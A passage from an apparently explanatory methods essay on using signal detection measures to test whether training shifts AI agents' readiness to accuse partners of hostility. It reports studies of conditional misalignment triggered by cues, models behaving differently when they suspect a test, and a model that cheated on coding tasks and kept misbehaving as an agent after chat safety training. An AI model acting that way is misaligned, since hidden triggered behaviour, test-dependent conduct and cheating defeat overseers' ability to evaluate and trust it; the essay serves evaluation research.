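| 50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | ±1.25 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.60 | ±0.62 |
| 800 | 0.15 | 0.30 | ±0.31 |

Dong and colleagues ran equivalence tests on their four distilled models. For two of them, they could put a limit of ±0.12 on the change in slope, but the data for the other two were too noisy to decide. Cacioli used simulations to set the limit for AUC, which was at most 0.016.

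Even an accurate estimate of d' can mislead if the hostile and harmless curves have different widths, because moving the criterion can then change the computed d' even if discrimination stays the same. On a test of whether a question contains enough information to answer it, criterion distillation moved Qwen3-8B's c by −1.97 and raised its computed d' by 0.72, but Dong and colleagues found that the AUC stayed within .02 of its earlier value. The model's z-ROC had a slope of 1.42, and a criterion shift that large along such a line should by itself raise the computed d' by about 0.68.

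Post-training might also change the widths of the distributions. At a temperature of 1, Cacioli measured a z-ROC slope of .78 for the base version of Llama 3 and .63 for the instruction-trained version on the same questions. So developers who have ratings or answer scores should also test whether the AUC or d_a changed.

### From results to likely causes

If b2 is above zero and b3 is close to zero, the criterion has fallen, but any of the four causes described earlier could be responsible. The other steps of the procedure help separate them.

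| Likely cause | Verdicts | Probability of hostility, asked separately | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse discrimination | b3 below 0; b2 may change too | Separates attacks from accidents less well | If c also moved, the product of c and d' is about the same as before |
| Altered evidence | b2 above 0, b3 near 0 | Higher | The difference remains when the prompt states a base rate |
| Altered prior | b2 above 0, b3 near 0 | Higher, even before the agent sees any evidence | The difference shrinks when the prompt states a base rate |
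| Altered implicit costs | b2 above 0, b3 near 0 | Unchanged | The agent accuses at a lower probability than before, and the difference shrinks when the prompt states the costs |
| Preference for an answer word | b2 above 0, b3 near 0 | Unchanged | The shift changes sign when the question is reversed |

No one has checked this proposed table against agents with known faults. Its least reliable part is the effect of a stated base rate, because most of Laubrock's post-trained models overreacted to one and the base models underreacted. Stating a rate of 50% reduces the problem, because the log prior odds are then zero and it makes no difference whether an agent gives them too much or too little weight. But an agent that ignores the stated rate will keep its old prior, and its results will look like altered evidence.

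The prompt that asks for a probability should not mention costs, because stating them changed the reported probabilities in the code-review experiment. Several causes can also act together. In the distilled models, a preference for "Yes" seems to have combined with a readiness to act.

### Shifts that disappear in the average

Training might make an agent suspicious only of certain partners or topics. Suppose its criterion falls by one standard deviation for one supplier, which accounts for a tenth of the test cases, and stays the same for everyone else. False alarms about that supplier rise from 16% to 50%. Across all cases, they rise only from 16% to 19%, and c falls by 0.1, which is too little for a test with 200 cases of each kind to detect reliably.

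Opposite shifts are even harder to recognise. If c falls by 0.5 for half the partners and rises by 0.5 for the other half, the overall c stays at 0 while the computed d' drops from 2 to about 1.8. This would look to a developer like a slight loss of sensitivity, although the agent separates hostile from harmless cases as well as before within each half.

Language models can learn behaviour this selective. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or malicious answers to a set of ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful or malicious.

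In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The share rose to 25% when a system prompt asked the model to format its answers as Python code. Training first on the insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations did not remove the effect either. These experiments measured harmful answers, not hostile readings, but an agent trained on attacks by one kind of partner might show the same pattern.

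Dubiński and colleagues found these effects with pairs of questions that differed only in the cue. A hostility test could likewise change only the partner's name, company, language or topic in a log, using the cues that were most common among the attacks in the training data. The experimenter would then add the cue and its interactions with S and T to the regression. The cue × T interaction shows whether training changed c more when the cue was present.

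An experimenter who tries twenty cues should expect about one of them to look significant by chance. In Kaplan's preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not move, but two kinds clearly changed. To guard against chance results, Kaplan wrote new questions for those two and used only the new answers. For one of them, the estimated effect of fully harmful training shrank from about 18 points to 12, as estimates selected for being large tend to do when retested.

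### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that recognises a test might accuse fewer partners to look fair, or accuse more because it expects the testers to have planted attacks. Either reaction could distort a comparison of checkpoints if training also changed how often the agent suspects a test. Kaplan found signs that training can do this. On 11% to 15% of the questions, the reasoning of the original Qwen3.5-9B and its medically trained versions mentioned being tested. The figure was 34% for a version trained on risky financial advice.

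The effect of test awareness on behaviour is hard to predict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which steering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, by amounts and in directions that differed between models. But when Kaplan put 100 harmful medical answers in the original Qwen's prompt, the model mentioned testing on 75% of the questions, and its answers to the questions about resources and access hardly changed.

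*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* points out that asking an agent afterwards whether it was in a test doesn't reveal whether it had noticed while answering the original prompt. Kaplan instead had two other models rate how much each question looked like a test. Among the 30 questions about resources and access, answers to those that looked most like tests had not changed more than answers to the others. But the average rating over all the questions was 6 out of 7, so the comparison included few that resembled ordinary use.

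A better design would present each case both as an exam question and as an event midway through a long working session. If b2 is similar in both forms, the shift is unlikely to be due to the agent suspecting a test. If b2 differs, the working session is probably the better guide to how the agent behaves in use, although a capable agent may recognise the session as a test too.

### Judgments that differ from actions

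An agent could call a partner's conduct accidental and still lock the partner out, or call it an attack and do nothing. No experiment described here compares a model's stated judgments of hostility with its actions towards the same partner. The nearest evidence is in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, which compares different measures of a judgment. The model's ratings, free text and activations indicated different judgments of the whistleblower.

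Training can also widen the gap between how a model behaves in chat and how it behaves as an agent. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made its answers look good in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

The experimenter should fit the regression twice, once to the agent's verdicts and once to its actions when given real controls in a simulated workplace. If only the actions shifted, the agent's estimates of intent may be sound, and developers should look at how heavily it weighs each kind of mistake when it acts, or at a habit of using certain controls. If only the verdicts shifted, its partners may notice no change in how it treats them, but its reports could turn colleagues against them. The experimenter should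 count asking for an explanation separately from accusing and ignoring.

### A threshold that was right in training

A lower criterion can be the right result of training. If 73% of the partners in a training exercise are attackers and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion for an agent with a d' of 2 is −0.5. Training that produces Agent Y under these conditions has worked. But if its developers then move the agent to an office where almost everyone is harmless, its criterion will be too low.

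Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, studied how good behaviour can carry over to the wrong setting. In one experiment, they trained four models on examples in which keeping or sharing data was appropriate, such as saving research data so others could repeat a study. They then asked the models about situations where privacy mattered, such as what to do with app users' data. The share of misaligned answers rose from between 0.2% and 2.4% before training to between 12% and 31% afterwards. On a standard set of general questions, it stayed below 1%.

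Developers could not have prevented this by removing bad examples, because every example was appropriate in its own setting. Bakman and colleagues found that adding good examples from the affected setting reliably helped, but adding general safety examples did not, even when there were four times as many as the original ones. Their experiments don't separate sensitivity from criterion, so we can't tell from them whether a threshold for hostility would carry over in the same way.

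To find out whether this has happened, developers can estimate the base rate and the harm each kind of error does, both in training and in the agent's actual job, and work out the best criterion for each setting. If the agent's c fits the training conditions but not the job, they can state the job's base rate and error harms in the prompt and measure c again. If c moves close to the best criterion for the job, the agent may need only a better prompt. If c doesn't move, the agent needs training cases from the job itself or a threshold set outside the model.

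Setting a threshold may not take many labelled cases. Dong and colleagues steered five models towards acting and tested them on five benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, often because the model was already ready enough to act. When they used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the steering, accuracy fell in only one combination.
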